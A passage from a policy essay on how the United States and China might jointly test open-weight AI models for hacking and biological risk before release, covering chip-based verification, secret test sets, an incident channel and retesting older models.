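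*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to do this using a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to see inside. The company would load the encrypted weights, and the tester would load the encrypted questions. A program that both sides had inspected would run the test and release only the score and a hash of the model. The chip would sign the result with a secret key, so an inspector could tell that it came from that chip and that nobody had altered it.

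The theory is nearly complete for basic tests, but existing chips may not be secure enough for rival states. If the Chinese government could extract the secret key, it could sign a false score. The company that designed the chip might also have left itself a way in, so China and the United States would each have reason to distrust the other's chips. Heron's test is also much more complex than a basic test, because the testers have to retrain the model and connect it to 40 networks.

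Open-weight models might not need anything so elaborate. Heron's developer plans to release the weights to everyone in a few months, so it has much less to lose than a closed developer from showing them to a tester early. The main danger is that the tester leaks the weights before the planned release. Two teams could reduce that danger by working on a machine with no internet connection, in a room that both of them guard. This would still let them retrain the model properly.

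The Singapore Consensus is evidence that specialists in both countries might accept such checks. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it after a meeting in May 2026, and its steering committee included Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. It describes carefully defined risk thresholds as a possible "area of mutual interest", where competitors can work together without giving much away, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share air safety information. It puts chips that can prove compliance across borders in the same category.

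The aviation comparison is only partly convincing. Boeing doesn't gain when an Airbus crashes, because frightened passengers avoid both, but a government may gain a great deal from a model that can break into a rival's networks. The contributors also covered research but not policy, so they didn't have to choose a cut-off or say who would enforce it. They included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance, but nobody listed an affiliation with Z.ai or Moonshot, which made the open-weight models that were best at hacking in the second half of 2026.

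### When the test is a secret

Sharing tests can also spread the knowledge that a threshold is supposed to contain. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous needs hard questions and correct answers, so the answer key is partly a set of instructions. It also shows a rival which steps the other country's experts think matter most.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. It also examines whether cooperation could advance the partner's AI capabilities or create opportunities for harm. Both seem possible in joint testing, because the training that brings out a model's full hacking ability for a test can also be used to make a better hacking model, and a visiting tester might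 tamper with the machines.

The two countries could compare biology tests without exchanging questions. Each would write its own secret set of questions and try it on the same five open-weight models. If the same two models scored above the threshold on both tests, that would be only weak evidence that the tests agree, because two tests that each picked two models at random would match one time in ten. Using 15 or 20 models would give stronger evidence.

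Hacking tests are easier to share. Testers can build practice networks from old flaws that nearly everyone has fixed, so the answers would help few criminals. But a model's training data may describe those flaws, which would make the model look more skilled than it is. That error would tend to delay a release unnecessarily, which is less dangerous than allowing an unsafe one. This is another reason to begin with a hacking threshold, as the London signers did.

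### What the official channel could carry

The US–China incident channel doesn't yet have the staff for any of this. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as little more than an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical group behind it. The two countries also lack shared criteria for when to send an alert and how to respond, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes.

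By the time an alert about Heron reached the American government on 2 April, thousands of people might already have the file. That is a good reason to make developers' pre-release duties the next topic of discussion, as Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin.

The same channel could carry a short notice before each major open release, even without a shared cut-off. The notice would give the model's name, the planned release date, the test used, the score, whether the testers had retrained the model and when defenders got access. Most of this would become public within weeks anyway, so a company would give away little by sending it early. British and American testers published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 days before the promised release of its weights. But a finance minister and a vice-premier would each need specialists to explain the score.

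Other proposals are more modest. Before the September summit, the American side floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. That would be weaker than even the common tests, because each company could choose its own method. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries share AI research and agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might start with technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

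Companies might test one another's models without waiting for diplomats, but the precedent is discouraging. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are American and subject to the same laws, and customers could already use the models. A Chinese and an American company testing each other's unreleased models would have far more to disagree about.

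Common tests are therefore the most realistic next step, especially as Bessent already expects the two sides to exchange testing methods. Matching rules would require the Trump administration to accept mandatory delays, which it has ruled out. A compact would also require both governments to accept outsiders' verdicts on their own companies.

### Other countries' developers and older models

A deal between two governments wouldn't bind a developer in France or South Korea. Yang considers this the main weakness of copying the Cold War hotline. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they know where the weapons are, while AI models spread almost anywhere. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese models' share of the traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September.

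Given those figures, a deal between China and the United States could achieve a lot at first. If people around the world mostly use Chinese and American models, delays in both countries would protect many people elsewhere. France's Mistral may be easier to include later than a company with no safety obligations. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral committed to the European Union's code of practice, which encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release.

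The two governments could also forbid websites such as Hugging Face from hosting a very capable new model without a result from the common test. A determined developer could still post the weights elsewhere, but fewer people would find them, and businesses would be wary of using them. The rule would also have to cover subsidiaries. Otherwise, Heron's developer could send the weights to an office abroad and publish them from there.

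A release threshold cannot affect models that are already public, and these may become more dangerous as people find better tools and training methods for them. A model that broke into 10 of the 40 practice networks when it was released might break into 22 a year later, even if its developer had changed nothing. Governments should therefore retest the most capable older models from time to time. When one of them crosses the threshold, warning the other government through the incident channel would be one of the few useful responses left.
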